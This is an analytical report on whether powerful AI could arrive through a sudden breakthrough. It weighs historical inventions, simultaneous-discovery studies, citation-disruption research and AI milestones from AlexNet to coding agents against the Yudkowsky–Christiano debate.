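Nobody started on the atomic bomb earlier and spent less each year because physicists did not realise that it was possible until it was already worth a large share of national income. Grace also considered a general theory in which projects get a little cheaper every year and people carry them out as soon as they become worthwhile, so that nothing suddenly becomes a great bargain. The bomb's enormous cost seems to fit, but she rejected this explanation because nobody had considered a bomb a few years earlier and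 decided that it was too expensive. Late understanding of a very valuable goal may be the most dangerous combination, because it lets spending rise from almost nothing to billions before any rival has begun.

Large rises in spending do not reliably produce sudden breakthroughs. Stine compared the atomic bomb project with the Apollo Moon programme, which cost about $98 billion in 2008 dollars, and with American energy research after the oil crises of the 1970s, which cost $118 billion over 35 years. Funding rose and fell rapidly in all three, but people generally regard the energy programmes as less successful. Stine attributes this partly to their goals and customers. The bomb and the Moon landing each had one clear goal and a government customer, while energy research had several conflicting goals and had to produce things that private buyers wanted. On a smaller scale, Langley spent about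 seventy times as much as the Wrights but failed because he spent it on the wrong part of the problem.

### Two readings of the same histories

A gradualist can accept all four cases, because none of the jumps came in a crowded field. Heavier-than-air flight, digital cash, and ceramics within superconductivity were small fields, and nuclear weapons were a new field whose spending exploded. Neither condition would hold for powerful AI if, as Christiano expects, companies are already spending as much on it as the supply of skilled people allows. On this reading, the cases support the claim that crowding makes jumps less likely.

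Bitcoin is hard to fit with Christiano's expectations about research. He told Yudkowsky that he is surprised when research produces something worth much more than it cost, though a tenfold return would not surprise him in a case chosen for its success. Bitcoin cost almost nothing to develop, and its market value passed $1 trillion in early 2021, twelve years after its launch. Even if most of that value is speculation, people wanted Bitcoin very much and had overlooked how to make it.

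Yudkowsky's reading starts from which designs are possible, regardless of what the crowd is doing. The energy in a uranium nucleus and the properties of a particular ceramic existed before anyone looked for them. A crowd can affect when people find such things and how many find them at once, but it cannot add intermediate steps that are not physically possible. The superconductors are his best case for looking outside the main area of investment, since both theory and long experience had steered the crowd away from ceramics.

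The two readings disagree most about what a large field looks like just before a breakthrough. Gradualists expect the important approach to be visibly promising and well funded by then. Yudkowsky thinks the AI field could spend a trillion dollars and still resemble superconductivity in 1985. The history of superconductors supports him on how the first discovery happened and Christiano on what followed, because the field caught up almost immediately. That quick catch-up would be less reassuring if the first group to reach 93 kelvin had been able to do something irreversible with its discovery in February 1987.

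### What chosen cases cannot show

Histories of inventions chosen for their suddenness cannot show how often sudden breakthroughs happen, or whether they happen less in crowded fields. If 90 per cent of research fields had only a few people working in them and crowding made no difference, nine in ten sudden breakthroughs would still come from small fields. To show that crowding matters, we would need to know how many small fields had no breakthrough, and these histories leave those fields out.

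These histories also leave out failures that looked similar beforehand. In March 1989 the chemists Stanley Pons and Martin Fleischmann announced that they had produced nuclear fusion in a jar at room temperature. They were outsiders with a neglected method and a small budget, working on a problem that governments had spent billions trying to solve. Within weeks, laboratories around the world tried to repeat the experiment, as they had with the superconductors two years earlier, and most found no fusion. A forecaster who had learned only from successful outsiders would have overestimated the chance that the claim was true.

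Looking only at sudden inventions also makes it seem that new basic science often produces large jumps. Grace guessed that the twentieth century had about 70 revisions of basic science as important as the discovery of ceramic superconductors, and only two of her ten large jumps, the bomb and the 93-kelvin superconductor, followed closely from such a revision. So even a fundamental surprise rarely produces a large jump in something useful. The four cases do refute the strongest form of gradualism, which holds that competition always removes large steps in advance. But Christiano claims only that most progress in well-funded fields is gradual, and four exceptions cannot refute that.

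## Evidence from discoveries made by several teams at once

If two teams make the same discovery within weeks of each other, neither had a long lead, and the world would have had the discovery at about the same time even if only one team had made it. Simultaneous discoveries show how close the runner-up was, which performance records usually leave out. They are evidence about whether one actor was far ahead, not about whether progress was sudden, because two laboratories can announce the same enormous jump on the same day.

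### Early lists

In 1922 the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas published a list, collected from histories of science and technology, of 148 discoveries and inventions that two or more people had made independently. Four astronomers discovered sunspots in 1611, for example, and Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray both invented the telephone in 1876.

Many of the entries are less simultaneous than these. About 90 entries give one definite date for every claimant. In just over half of those, the first two claimants were at most a year apart, but in about one in six they were at least ten years apart. Gregor Mendel's work on heredity counts as a multiple because three botanists rediscovered his results in 1900, but he had presented them 35 years earlier, in 1865. Ogburn and Thomas also included the flying machine, listing both the Wrights and Langley as claimants despite Langley's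 failures.

The sociologist Robert Merton studied 264 cases of multiple discovery for a 1961 paper. In *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science* (1963), he wrote that discoveries become "virtually inevitable" once the necessary knowledge and tools exist and enough investigators are concentrating on a problem. The last condition is close to what this report calls a crowded field.

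Merton's 1961 paper went further and proposed that "all scientific discoveries are in principle multiples", as *Classics in Historiography of Science* quotes him. On this view, discoveries made only once are the ones that need explaining. He pointed to the physicist Henry Cavendish, who left unpublished many discoveries that others later made again. The proposal is hard to refute, since anyone can suppose that an unknown rival was about to succeed. Nor can it be tested with the lists of multiples, because they leave out discoveries made only once.

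### Simonton's model

The psychologist Dean Simonton argued that chance could produce lists of simultaneous discoveries. The historian Derek de Solla Price had already compared ideas to a thousand apples on a tree, with a thousand people each reaching blindly for one. About 368 apples will have no hand on them, 368 will have one, and 264 will have two or more. Those 264 represent ideas that more than one person discovers.

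In Simonton's version, each idea has an average of $\mu$ (mu) independent successes, and the number of successes follows a Poisson distribution, the usual model for counts of rare, unrelated events. The chance that exactly $k$ teams succeed is $\mu^k e^{-\mu}/k!$. Among the ideas that somebody finds, the share that are multiples is

$$1-\frac{\mu}{e^{\mu}-1}$$

| Average successes per idea | Ideas nobody finds | Multiples, as a share of discoveries made |
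|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 95% | 2.5% |
| 0.5 | 61% | 23% |
| 1 | 37% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.7% | 97% |

If a bigger crowd raises the average number of teams that find each idea from one to five, nearly every discovery is made by more than one team and hardly any idea goes unfound. But even an average of one produces plenty of discoveries made by several teams, while leaving more than a third of the ideas undiscovered, so a long list of such discoveries does not show that discoveries are inevitable.

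Merton's cases can be compared with what the model predicts for 264 multiples when the average is one:

| Independent discoverers | Merton's cases | Model |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 179 | 184 |
| 3 | 51 | 61 |
| 4 | 17 | 15 |
| 5 | 6 | 3 |
| 6 or more | 11 | 0.6 |

The fit is good up to four discoverers and poor after that. In *Is Science Inevitable?*, Li, Lin and Wu (2025) found the same long tail in Simonton's own collection of 1,434 multiples and in two modern datasets.

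The model assumes that every idea is equally likely to attract successful teams. We would expect a long tail if a few ideas attract far more people than the rest, though historians may also have searched harder for co-discoverers of famous ideas. The model also assumes that teams succeed independently and that the first success doesn't stop the others. The lists leave out single discoveries, the most common case, so nobody can check the model's prediction for them. The model counts successes without dating them, so we can't use it to estimate how long anyone's lead lasted.

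### Searching citation records

Citation databases let researchers look for multiples without depending on historians. Li and colleagues used the disruption index, which sorts later papers into three groups. $N_i$ papers cite the paper in question but none of its references, $N_j$ cite both, and $N_k$ cite only the references. The index is

$$D=\frac{N_i-N_j}{N_i+N_j+N_k}$$

If 60 later papers cite only the new paper, 10 cite it together with older work and 30 cite only the older work, $D$ is 0.5. Li and colleagues argue that a high score means a paper has displaced its most-cited reference as the standard work on a problem. As evidence, they found that high-scoring papers shared a field with their most-cited reference 62 per cent of the time, compared with 1.5 per cent expected by chance. They therefore treat two papers that displaced the same reference as functionally equivalent, meaning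 that either could have taken the other's place. For example, papers by Alan Turing and Alonzo Church both displaced Kurt Gödel's 1931 paper on the limits of mathematical proof.

Researchers selected 12,564 articles with at least 100 citations and an index above 0.2 from more than 40 million, and grouped those with the same most-cited reference. They concluded that breakthroughs come in multiples and are inevitable under the right conditions. That conclusion seems too strong. They report 624 multiples, which would need to average about ten papers each for most of the 12,564 to belong to one. Sharing a reference also doesn't prove that two teams worked independently. One of their examples pairs James Watson and Francis Crick's paper on the structure of DNA with one by Rosalind Franklin and Raymond Gosling, but Watson and Crick had used Franklin's data.

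*Uncovering simultaneous breakthroughs with a robust measure of disruptiveness* (Kim, Kojaku and Ahn, 2025) identifies a more specific weakness in the index. On 11 November 1974, two teams announced the same new particle, the J/psi meson. Because their papers cited each other, later papers that cited both counted as citing a paper along with its references, and one paper's index fell from 0.80 to −0.64. A search that keeps only high scores will therefore miss some of the clearest simultaneous discoveries.

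Kim and colleagues instead trained a model that places each paper at two points in an abstract space, one reflecting the work it drew on and the other reflecting the later work that drew on it. Two papers from the same year are candidates for a simultaneous discovery if each one's later influence is more like the other's than like any other paper's. The team found 18,417 such pairs among about 330,000 physics papers. They checked the 80 most-cited papers by hand and classed 64 as simultaneous discoveries, but in 30 of those the same authors had split one finding between papers, which left 34 with an independent rival.

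Bikard (2020), in *Idea twins*, used a simpler method to find simultaneous discoveries in biomedical research. It looks for pairs of papers that scientists repeatedly cite together inside one pair of brackets, because they probably regard such papers as the same finding. This produced 10,927 pairs, many of which journals had published back to back. The method can find only fairly well-cited papers, and it misses cases where one team got nearly all the credit.

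### How common multiples are

None of these searches shows what share of all discoveries are multiples. Clancy's *How common is independent discovery?* reviews studies that come closer to measuring this. In a 1966 survey of 1,947 academics, 63 per cent said someone had beaten them to a result at least once in their careers, and 1.2 per cent said it had already happened on their current project. If people are on average halfway through a project, that implies a risk of about 2.5 per cent per project. Clancy estimates the risk for academic papers in general at 2 to 3 per cent. For American patents, he found that formal disputes over who invented something first affected about 0.02 per cent of applications.

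If a team drops an idea and the chance of someone else publishing it is 2 to 3 per cent a year, the chance that it is still unpublished after 20 years is 54 to 67 per cent. At 10 per cent a year, which Clancy thinks plausible for important ideas, that chance is 12 per cent.

Wars provide a rough test because they separated scientists who would otherwise have read each other's work. During the First World War, the topics of papers from the two sides drifted apart each year instead of developing in parallel. In the Cold War, Soviet and American mathematicians specialised in different areas, and even a large and able community could go decades without finding what the other knew. The Harvard mathematician Persi Diaconis said that one problem had stumped him for 20 years, and he had asked everyone in America who might know the answer, before he learned that Soviet scientists had done a lot of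 work on such problems.

Clancy concludes that independent discovery is fairly common when people can see in advance that an idea will be important. Few people pursue ideas whose importance becomes clear only afterwards, so the discoverer of such an idea may have no close rival. Yudkowsky draws this distinction with his term "secrets", so frequent simultaneous discovery among obvious goals is weak evidence about the ideas he worries about.

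### Races for protein structures

The best evidence on how far the losing teams were behind the winners comes from structural biology, where researchers work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins. In *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*, Hill and Stein (2025) used the Protein Data Bank, an archive where scientists must deposit a structure before they publish it. The archive usually keeps each deposit secret for two to six months. If two teams deposited the same or a very similar protein before either structure became public, they were racing without knowing each other's results.

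Hill and Stein found 1,611 such races between 1999 and 2017, involving about 5 per cent of projects. On average, the losers' structures became public about four months after the winners'. Small accidents can apparently decide who comes first. In one race, a team at Leiden collected its data seven months before a team at the University of California, Irvine, but the Irvine team deposited its structure a week earlier and published two months earlier.

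These leads are short partly because of how a race is defined. A team two years behind would not have deposited its structure in time to count. But Hill and Stein left out ties and races with less than two weeks between the two releases, and including them would have shortened the average lead.

A separate analysis covered 1,778 teams that had collected their data but had not deposited a structure when a rival published. They released their own structures an average of 2.1 years after the rival. When the 979 comparable late-stage losers are included, the average delay is about a year and a half. Some of this delay was voluntary, because teams that learned they had lost often added more structures or studied what the protein does. They could also use the winner's published structure to help work out their own.

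Teams that lost a race at a late stage received 21 per cent fewer citations than the winners, or 44 per cent of the pair's total, whereas the 822 biologists whom Hill and Stein surveyed expected them to receive 59 per cent fewer. The biologists also put the chance of losing a race between submission and publication at 27 per cent, but the actual figure was about 3 per cent. People in a competitive field may therefore believe that rivals are much closer than they are.

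### Do bigger crowds bring shorter leads?

Important proteins attract more teams. In Clancy's account of Hill and Stein's work, the most popular group of similar proteins received almost 50 times as many submissions as the typical group. Proteins that teams raced to solve also received more citations, 26 in five years compared with 17 for the others. This supports the idea that valuable problems draw more teams, which leads to several teams making the same discovery, at least where everyone can list the targets in advance. Competition also makes teams hurry. Kellogg Insight (2025) reports that scientists in the most competitive races deposited their structures two months sooner than those working on lower-priority proteins, and that their work was significantly worse.

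The race formula predicts that leads shrink as more teams join, but nobody seems to have tested this by comparing discoveries with different numbers of rivals. There is also little sign that simultaneous discoveries become more common as science grows. The 1966 survey implies a rate of about 2.5 per cent per project, and Clancy gives 2.9 per cent of proteins for 1999 to 2017, when there were far more scientists. The comparison is only suggestive because the figures come from different fields and methods. Scientists may keep the rate low by moving into new specialities when the old ones become crowded, so that a field can grow without putting more teams on each problem.

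A team that sees a rival's paper may abandon its project and leave no record, which makes simultaneous discoveries look rarer and the winner's lead look longer. In the Protein Data Bank, which still shows projects abandoned after a structure was deposited, losing a race raised the chance that a team would never publish from about 12 to 15 per cent. Teams that gave up before depositing a structure are still missing. Lists of famous simultaneous discoveries have the opposite bias, since historians remember close races.

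### Leads in using a shared discovery

Two teams that make the same discovery can benefit from it very differently. In Hill and Stein's data, a well-known laboratory that beat a little-known one received 65 per cent of the pair's citations, but a little-known laboratory that beat a well-known one received 46 per cent. Bikard and Marx, in *The Location of Academic Institutions and Knowledge Flow to Industry*, compared simultaneous discoveries made in different places and found that corporate inventors tend to overlook those made far from centres of commercial research in the same field.

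Teams can share credit for scientific discoveries, as Bikard told INSEAD Knowledge, but not for technological inventions. Bell reached the patent office only a few hours before Gray, according to (Roughly) Daily (2025). The resulting lawsuit cost millions of dollars and ended in favour of Bell's company in 1879. The company's main patents then kept competitors out of the American telephone business until the 1890s, so a lead of a few hours gave it an advantage that lasted well over a decade. A capability that let its first owner block rivals by force could have the same effect without a patent.

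## Evidence from publication data on whether large fields still produce breakthroughs

Simultaneous discoveries cannot show whether a crowded field still has large discoveries left to make. Crowding could make progress smoother, with so many small advances that no single one stands out. Or it could make large steps rarer but no smaller, so that a field changes little for years and then moves as abruptly as ever, which would be much less reassuring. Researchers have tried to measure how often large steps happen by analysing citations among tens of millions of papers.

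### What the disruption index measures

Most of these studies use the disruption index, which Li and colleagues used to search for simultaneous breakthroughs. The index is near 1 when later papers cite a work without citing its references, and lower when they cite both or only the references. It measures whether a paper replaced earlier work, not how large an improvement it made.

The score also depends on the reference list, so the same paper can get different scores. Suppose a paper has one reference, and later 15 papers cite only the new paper, 5 cite both and 20 cite only the reference. The index is (15 − 5)/40, or 0.25. If the paper had listed four more works on the same topic, some of the 15 would probably have cited one of those too. With 8 papers citing only the new paper, 12 citing it along with an older work and 80 citing only older works, the index would be (8 − 12)/100, or −0.04.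 If a database has lost the reference list, all 20 papers that cite the new paper appear to cite only that paper, and the index is 1.

### Field size

*Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science* (Chu and Evans, 2021) compared 241 fields using 90 million papers, measuring a field's size by the number of papers published in it each year. Scientists in larger fields gave a bigger share of their citations to papers that were already highly cited, and the set of most-cited papers changed more slowly. The correlation between the rankings of the 50 most-cited papers in one year and the next was about 0.25 in fields with 1,000 papers a year and 0.74 in fields with 100,000.

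Chu and Evans suggest two reasons. Readers who cannot keep up with new papers judge each one by its relation to well-known work, which encourages authors to stay close to that work. New ideas may also arrive so fast that they compete for attention and none spreads through the whole field. Chu and Evans compare this to a sandpile, where grains that fall one at a time occasionally set off an avalanche across the whole pile, but grains that fall quickly cause many small slides that interfere with one another.

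The table gives their estimates of disruption by field size. The last column multiplies the first column by the third.

| Papers a year in the field | Share with an index above 0 | Share among the most disruptive 5% | Number among the most disruptive 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 49% | 8.8% | 88 |
| 10,000 | 27% | 3.6% | 360 |
| 100,000 | 13% | 0.6% | 600 |

A field with a hundred times as many papers has only about seven times as many highly disruptive ones. These papers make up a much smaller share of the larger field, but it still produces more of them each year, and the yearly number matters more to someone worried about a sudden breakthrough.

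Part of the fall in these shares may come from the index itself, if papers in larger fields have longer reference lists. This would not affect the findings about famous papers. Age is harder to rule out, because a young field may explore widely, settle on a few important papers and then grow. Chu and Evans report in *Supplementary Information for Slowed Canonical Progress in Large Fields of Science* that a tenfold increase in papers raised the correlation between yearly rankings by 0.09, about as much as 15 years of ageing. In electrical engineering, the largest field, individual authors also cited the most famous papers slightly more often as the field grew, so newcomers were not the only cause of the increase. The study still did not isolate fields that grew for outside reasons.

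### The dispute over declining disruption

Science as a whole has grown enormously, and Park, Leahey and Funk (2021) found in *The decline of disruptive science and technology* that the average paper became much less disruptive between 1945 and 2010. The average disruption index fell from 0.52 to 0.04 in the social sciences and from 0.36 to 0 in the physical sciences. Patents showed a similar decline. *Nature* published the study in 2023.

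Holst, Algaba and colleagues (2024), in *Dataset Artefacts are the Hidden Drivers of the Declining Disruptiveness in Science*, argued that missing references had caused much of this decline. The main analysis included 972,161 papers with an index of exactly 1, but a fault in plotting software had hidden them from a chart. In a similar database, 97 per cent of such papers had no recorded references. They looked up 100 of these and found that 93 did have references. Such errors became less common over time, so the average index fell. When they excluded scores of 1, the decline for papers almost disappeared and the decline for patents shrank substantially.

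In *Robust Evidence for Declining Disruptiveness*, Park, Leahey and Funk (2025) replied that the critics' own data were worse. About a fifth of the critics' sample was not research but items such as editorials, obituaries and children's books, which have no references to record. After excluding every work without references, they still found that the disruptiveness of the average paper had dropped by about 15.5 percentile points. Using the critics' statistical model on the original data, they estimated that the index for papers fell by 0.082, close to the gap between an average paper and a Nobel-winning one.

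That adjusted fall is statistically solid, but only about a fifth as large as the falls in the original averages. The critics have also softened their position. The version that *Nature* published is titled "Dataset artefacts can partially drive the measured decline in disruption", according to their university, VUB (2026). A smaller decline probably remains, and its exact size depends on how researchers correct for reference lists.

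For sudden breakthroughs, the number of highly disruptive papers matters more than the average disruption score. Park and colleagues found in 2021 that this number had stayed nearly constant despite the growth in publishing. Li, Lin and Wu (2025), in *Innovation by Displacement*, found the same for papers with a disruption index above 0.3 between 1965 and 2020. If longer reference lists have been pushing scores down, the true number may have risen. Neither result suggests that crowded fields have run out of breakthroughs to make.

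### Small teams and large ones

People often imagine the outsider who surprises a field as a small team, and *Large Teams Have Developed Science and Technology; Small Teams Have Disrupted It* (Wu, Wang and Evans, 2017; published in *Nature* in 2019) seemed to support this. Wu and colleagues found that solo authors were as likely as five-person teams to write a highly cited paper, but 72 per cent more likely to write a highly disruptive one. Small teams also drew more on older and less popular work. Nearly two thirds of the difference in disruptiveness remained when they compared papers by the same scientist in teams of different sizes.

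In *Large scientific teams are more, not less, disruptive*, Huang and Xie (2026) attribute the finding that larger teams are less disruptive to those teams' longer reference lists. When they randomly deleted references from larger teams' papers until the lists were as short as those of solo authors, disruption rose with team size. They also devised a measure that compares a paper with one of its references at a time and averages the scores. This average rose from 0.19 for solo authors to 0.25 for teams of ten or more.

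Wu and two other colleagues had already defended the original finding in Lin, Li and Wu (2025), *Team Size and Its Negative Impact on the Disruption Index*. They reported that it held after adjusting for reference length, and that counting citations for only five years misses the influence of small teams, which takes longer to appear. Huang and Xie, however, found that disruption rose with team size whether they counted citations for 2 years or for 30.

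Huang and Xie also tested their measure on papers that had won Nobel Prizes or other recognition. It ranked a recognised paper above an ordinary one 94 to 98 per cent of the time, compared with 26 to 79 per cent for the standard index. Part of this advantage may reflect popularity, because the measure gives higher scores to heavily cited papers and prize-winning papers are usually heavily cited. Suppose two papers each cite a work that has 100 citations, and 5 per cent of the later papers citing each of them also cite that work. If one paper has 1,000 citations and the other has 20, their scores are about 0.86 and 0.15. Papers by large teams also tend to be heavily cited, though less so than prize-winning papers.

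The evidence on team size is therefore unsettled. It is also weak evidence about small organisations, since a paper with two authors may come from a very large company.

### More researchers for the same progress

If a field keeps making large advances and adds many small ones, its progress should speed up, unless the small ones contribute little. Often progress hasn't sped up. The number of transistors on a chip has doubled about every two years for decades, but Li and colleagues, citing the economist Nicholas Bloom and his co-authors, write that keeping this pace now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), by Bloom and his co-authors, defines research productivity as the growth rate of some measure divided by the number of researchers working to improve it. For the economy as a whole, research productivity halves roughly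 every 13 years, so the number of researchers has to double in that time to keep growth steady.

Falling research productivity doesn't necessarily make progress smoother. If eighteen times as many researchers make eighteen times as many discoveries, each an eighteenth as large, then in the averaging model progress from year to year is about four times steadier. But if each discovery is as large as before and takes eighteen times as much work, the larger field makes only as many discoveries a year as it used to, and its progress is no steadier. Bloom's figures fit both cases because they measure total progress and total effort, not the size of individual discoveries. So we can't infer from falling productivity that large jumps have become unlikely.

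### Ideas in computer science since 1990

In *Stronger artificial intelligence breakthroughs hasten their own exhaustion*, Lu, Bao and colleagues (2026) studied whether a growing field can use up the variety of ideas that its next breakthrough needs. They analysed about 7.2 million computer science papers from 1990 to 2025. The main dates in their analysis are 2012, when AlexNet showed how well large neural networks could recognise images, and 2017, when researchers introduced the Transformer, the design behind today's language models.

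They took the ten most distinctive keywords from each paper's abstract and measured how unequally papers were spread across keywords, using the Gini coefficient. The coefficient is 0 if every keyword appears equally often and approaches 1 if a few keywords account for nearly all appearances. It stayed at about 0.26 until 2017, then rose to 0.33 within eight years. Inequality in citations rose from 0.60 to a peak of 0.69 before falling slightly. AI's share of computer science papers grew from 40 per cent to more than 55 per cent.

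Lu and colleagues also classified each author's main area in each year as AI, systems or theory. Of 918,862 changes of area, 54 per cent were moves into AI. At most 46 per cent could have been moves out of AI, so authors moved into AI at least 70,000 more times than they moved out. These figures cover all 36 years, though, so they do not show whether moves into AI became more common after 2017.

Lu and colleagues tracked the supply of ideas by treating each noun in a title or abstract as an idea. A noun counted as established in a year if at least ten papers used it in that year and ten more in the next, and as dead after three years without meeting that standard. New nouns appeared faster after AlexNet and again after the Transformer, and then became rarer. The number of living nouns rose after each breakthrough but later fell below the S-shaped curve they had fitted to it. The drop was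 modest after AlexNet and severe after the Transformer. They also saw an early decline in the period of large language models but think it is too soon to be sure.

Their explanation is that a more successful breakthrough draws in more of the field and leaves fewer alternatives to build a successor from. Reviewers may also find it harder to recognise such alternatives. In 73,089 reviews of conference papers, reviewers' average confidence fell from 3.9 to 2.9 on a five-point scale between 2017 and 2025.

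Researchers found similar cycles in structural biology after improvements in cryo-electron microscopy, which images frozen proteins, and after AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts protein shapes. But AlphaFold led to relatively few new nouns, and the number of nouns in use recovered strongly, apparently because it revived old problems that nobody had been able to solve. So a breakthrough can reopen topics as well as exhaust them.

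Counting words is a reasonable way to measure what a field talks about, and the narrowing of keywords is probably real, since it appears whether Lu and colleagues use five, ten or fifteen keywords per paper. But some of it may come from AI's growing share of computer science, because a field with one dominant area can look narrower even if that area is as varied as ever. Papers that all use the term "language model" may also take very different approaches.

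Nouns are a poorer measure of ideas, because a new name for an old method counts as a new idea, while a new method with a familiar name doesn't count at all. "Attention", for example, was an ordinary word long before it became the name of the Transformer's central mechanism. Checks with phrases instead of single nouns gave similar results, but phrases have the same weakness. The fitted curves deserve particular caution because each has six adjustable numbers, and the AlexNet period, 2012 to 2017, gives at most six yearly figures to fit.

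The word counts also can't measure the size of any advance or how well AI systems work. Those systems improved very quickly while the vocabulary narrowed, so this narrowing doesn't necessarily mean slower progress. At most, the study shows that computer scientists now write about more similar topics.

### Whether AI's citations are unusually lumpy

Hanson treated citations as a test of whether AI research is lumpier than other research, and he expected to find that it isn't. His argument draws on a regularity that Radicchi, Fortunato and Castellano described in *Universality of citation distributions* (2008). Average citations per paper differ widely between fields, but the distributions nearly coincide when each paper's citations are divided by the average for its field and year. On the curve that fits them, the top 1 per cent of papers receive about 12 per cent of the citations. Under the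 averaging model, yearly progress in a field with 1,000 discoveries a year would vary by only about 6 per cent if citations measured the size of discoveries.

Citations probably do not measure a discovery's size in this way. The similar curves in very different fields may come from habits that scientists share, such as citing what others have already cited. Citations may also depend on a discovery's rank within its field, so the best paper of the year could get the same share of citations whether it was twice or a thousand times as important as the next.

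The regularity is also only approximate. In electrical and electronic engineering, Chu and Evans found that the top 1 per cent of papers received 8.6 per cent of citations when the field published about 10,000 papers a year and 16.7 per cent when it published 100,000. In Lu and colleagues' data, citation inequality rose from 0.60 to 0.69. If citations follow the same type of curve, the top 1 per cent's share would have grown from roughly 13 to 19 per cent.

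That rise counts slightly against Hanson's expectation, but Lu and colleagues did not compare it with other fields over the same years, and the rise could result from growth alone. Overall, citations provide little reason to think AI research is either exceptionally lumpy or ordinary.

### Fewer large steps or a shared blind spot

These studies could support opposite forecasts. A sudden breakthrough by anyone becomes less likely if a crowd takes the large steps early and leaves only small ones. But a crowd that converges on one approach leaves others almost unexplored, so the next large step may come from an outsider, as with Technology X. By the formula for correlated teams, a field that grows from 1,000 to 2,000 teams can fall from about 20 independent efforts to 10 if the correlation between teams rises from 0.05 to 0.1.

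The number of highly disruptive papers has held steady, which counts against the first forecast, at least for science as a whole. AI's history gives some support to the second. Lu and colleagues note that the approach now dominating the field was for decades a minority programme that most researchers had discarded. James Evans, a co-author of several of these studies, recommended in the University of Chicago's *Bigger teams aren’t always better in science and tech* that funders act more like venture capitalists and pay for many small, largely disconnected efforts, most of which will fail.

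However, the person who overturns a field may work in or near it. Li and colleagues found that the most disruptive papers usually address the same topic as the famous work they replace, and draw on conventional sources. Alan Turing's 1936 paper on computation cited the leading logicians of the day. The Transformer replaced the standard design for processing language, and specialists in the old design could understand the new one. Rivals should catch up faster with this kind of breakthrough than with one from a distant field.

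Yu, Rahwan and Jia (2025), in *Knowledge Independence Breeds Disruption but Limits Recognition*, found that papers that bring together separate lines of work, with references that do not cite one another, tended to be more disruptive. These papers also received fewer citations and took longer to gain recognition, and they have become less common over the past six decades. A crowd is therefore more likely to miss this kind of work, and its discoverer may have years before others notice.

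But crowds can also react quickly. Chu and Evans estimated that a paper that eventually joins the most-cited 0.1 per cent typically takes nine years to get there in a field with 1,000 papers a year, but less than a year in a field with 100,000. When thousands of people follow the same few papers, they may overlook an unusual idea for a long time and then all adopt it within months. A single actor's lead would then depend more on whether it published the idea than on how long the crowd had overlooked it. If a firm kept its method secret, there would be no paper to cite, and its rivals would have to infer the method from how its products performed.

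## Evidence from AI development since 2012

In 2012 only a few university groups were training large neural networks, but by the early 2020s several of the world's richest companies were competing to build them. If crowding makes breakthroughs smaller and shortens the leader's advantage, AI's early breakthroughs should have exceeded earlier trends by more than the later ones did, and rivals should have taken longer to match them. Evidence from one field can't establish that crowding caused any difference, because AI research also became much faster over the same years.

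### Three early breakthroughs

AlexNet, built by three researchers at the University of Toronto, won the 2012 ImageNet contest, in which programs labelled photographs using 1,000 categories. An error meant that the right label was not among a program's five guesses. The winning error rate had fallen from 28.2 per cent in 2010 to 25.8 per cent in 2011. AlexNet cut it to 16.4 per cent, while the best rival managed about 26 per cent. AlexNet was about three years ahead of the trend if errors were falling by the same number of percentage points each year, and about four years ahead if they were falling by the same proportion. Two data points make a very weak trend, so the estimate can't be more precise than "a few years".

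Rivals caught up with AlexNet within a year. Nearly all the leading teams in the 2013 contest used the same kind of network, and the winner's error rate was under 12 per cent. Shah and colleagues cite an estimate that by 2019 researchers could match AlexNet's accuracy with a forty-fourth of the computing power. Many teams worked on image recognition in 2012, but few used neural networks, so here again, whether the field was crowded depends on how it is defined.

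DeepMind's AlphaGo was the first program to beat professional Go players without a handicap. The strongest earlier programs, Zen and Crazy Stone, were each largely the work of one programmer, and around 2010 they were improving by roughly one amateur rank a year. In 2015, the single-computer version of AlphaGo was about 960 points above Crazy Stone on the rating scale DeepMind used, where a rank is worth about 230 points. The gap was therefore about four ranks, or four years of progress at the earlier rate. AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world, in March 2016. About a year later, the Chinese company Tencent had a program that regularly beat top professionals, though by then DeepMind had a much stronger version of AlphaGo.

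In his dialogue with Yudkowsky, Christiano attributed the ability to "pull an AlphaGo" to a large laboratory taking over from an individual programmer, and said the jump was still only "a few years". The ratings are roughly consistent with this. He expected progress in Go to look much smoother against research spending than against time. Yudkowsky argued that AlphaGo broke the trend in Go despite containing very little that was new to AI. Both descriptions can be true. For forecasting, the question is whether anyone could still make a similar jump in powerful AI. Christiano thought nobody could, because its developers would already be spending all they could afford.

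AlphaFold 2, also from DeepMind, is harder to fit into his account. Every two years, researchers test how well different methods predict protein structures that have not yet been published. Scores run from 0 to 100, and on the hardest proteins the best team's typical score stayed at 40 or below for a decade. DeepMind's first AlphaFold scored just under 60 in 2018, and AlphaFold 2 scored 87 in 2020. At the pace of the decade before 2018, that four-year gain would have taken many decades. But AlphaFold 2 was only about a year ahead of the trend from 2016 to 2018, so a forecaster who had treated the 2018 result as the start of a new trend would have been much less surprised by it.

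Yudkowsky and Christiano disagreed about what AlphaFold 2 showed. Yudkowsky thought that only DeepMind knew how to combine so many existing pieces into one working system. Christiano said he did not know how many people worked on the problem, and guessed that the result was worth little money. Protein prediction had dozens of academic groups but little spending, and probably none of the groups had DeepMind's engineers and computers. A University of Washington group came close to AlphaFold 2's accuracy about seven months later, after hearing DeepMind outline its method. Without that outline, the group might have needed much longer.

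### Later arrivals

The table compares these leads with three from the crowded period. The dates are those of public results or releases.

| Capability | First | Next | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognising photographs | AlexNet, autumn 2012 | Several teams, late 2013 | About a year |
| Beating top Go professionals | AlphaGo, March 2016 | Tencent's program, early 2017 | About a year |
| Predicting protein shapes | AlphaFold 2, November 2020 | University of Washington, July 2021 (slightly worse) | Over seven months |
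| Language model at the level of GPT-4 | OpenAI, March 2023 | Google, December 2023; Anthropic, March 2024 | Nine to twelve months |
| Model trained to reason at length before answering | OpenAI's o1-preview, September 2024 | DeepSeek-R1, January 2025 | Four months |
| Coding agent that works from a programmer's command line | Anthropic's Claude Code, February 2025 | OpenAI's Codex CLI, April 2025 | Two months |

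Leads seem to have shortened, but GPT-4 fits poorly with the claim about crowding. Google had far more money and researchers than OpenAI in 2023, and several well-funded start-ups were trying to catch up, yet OpenAI stayed ahead for most of a year. The coding row is the weakest evidence for shortening because it uses product launch dates. A company can quickly launch a similar product without a model that is equally good at using it.

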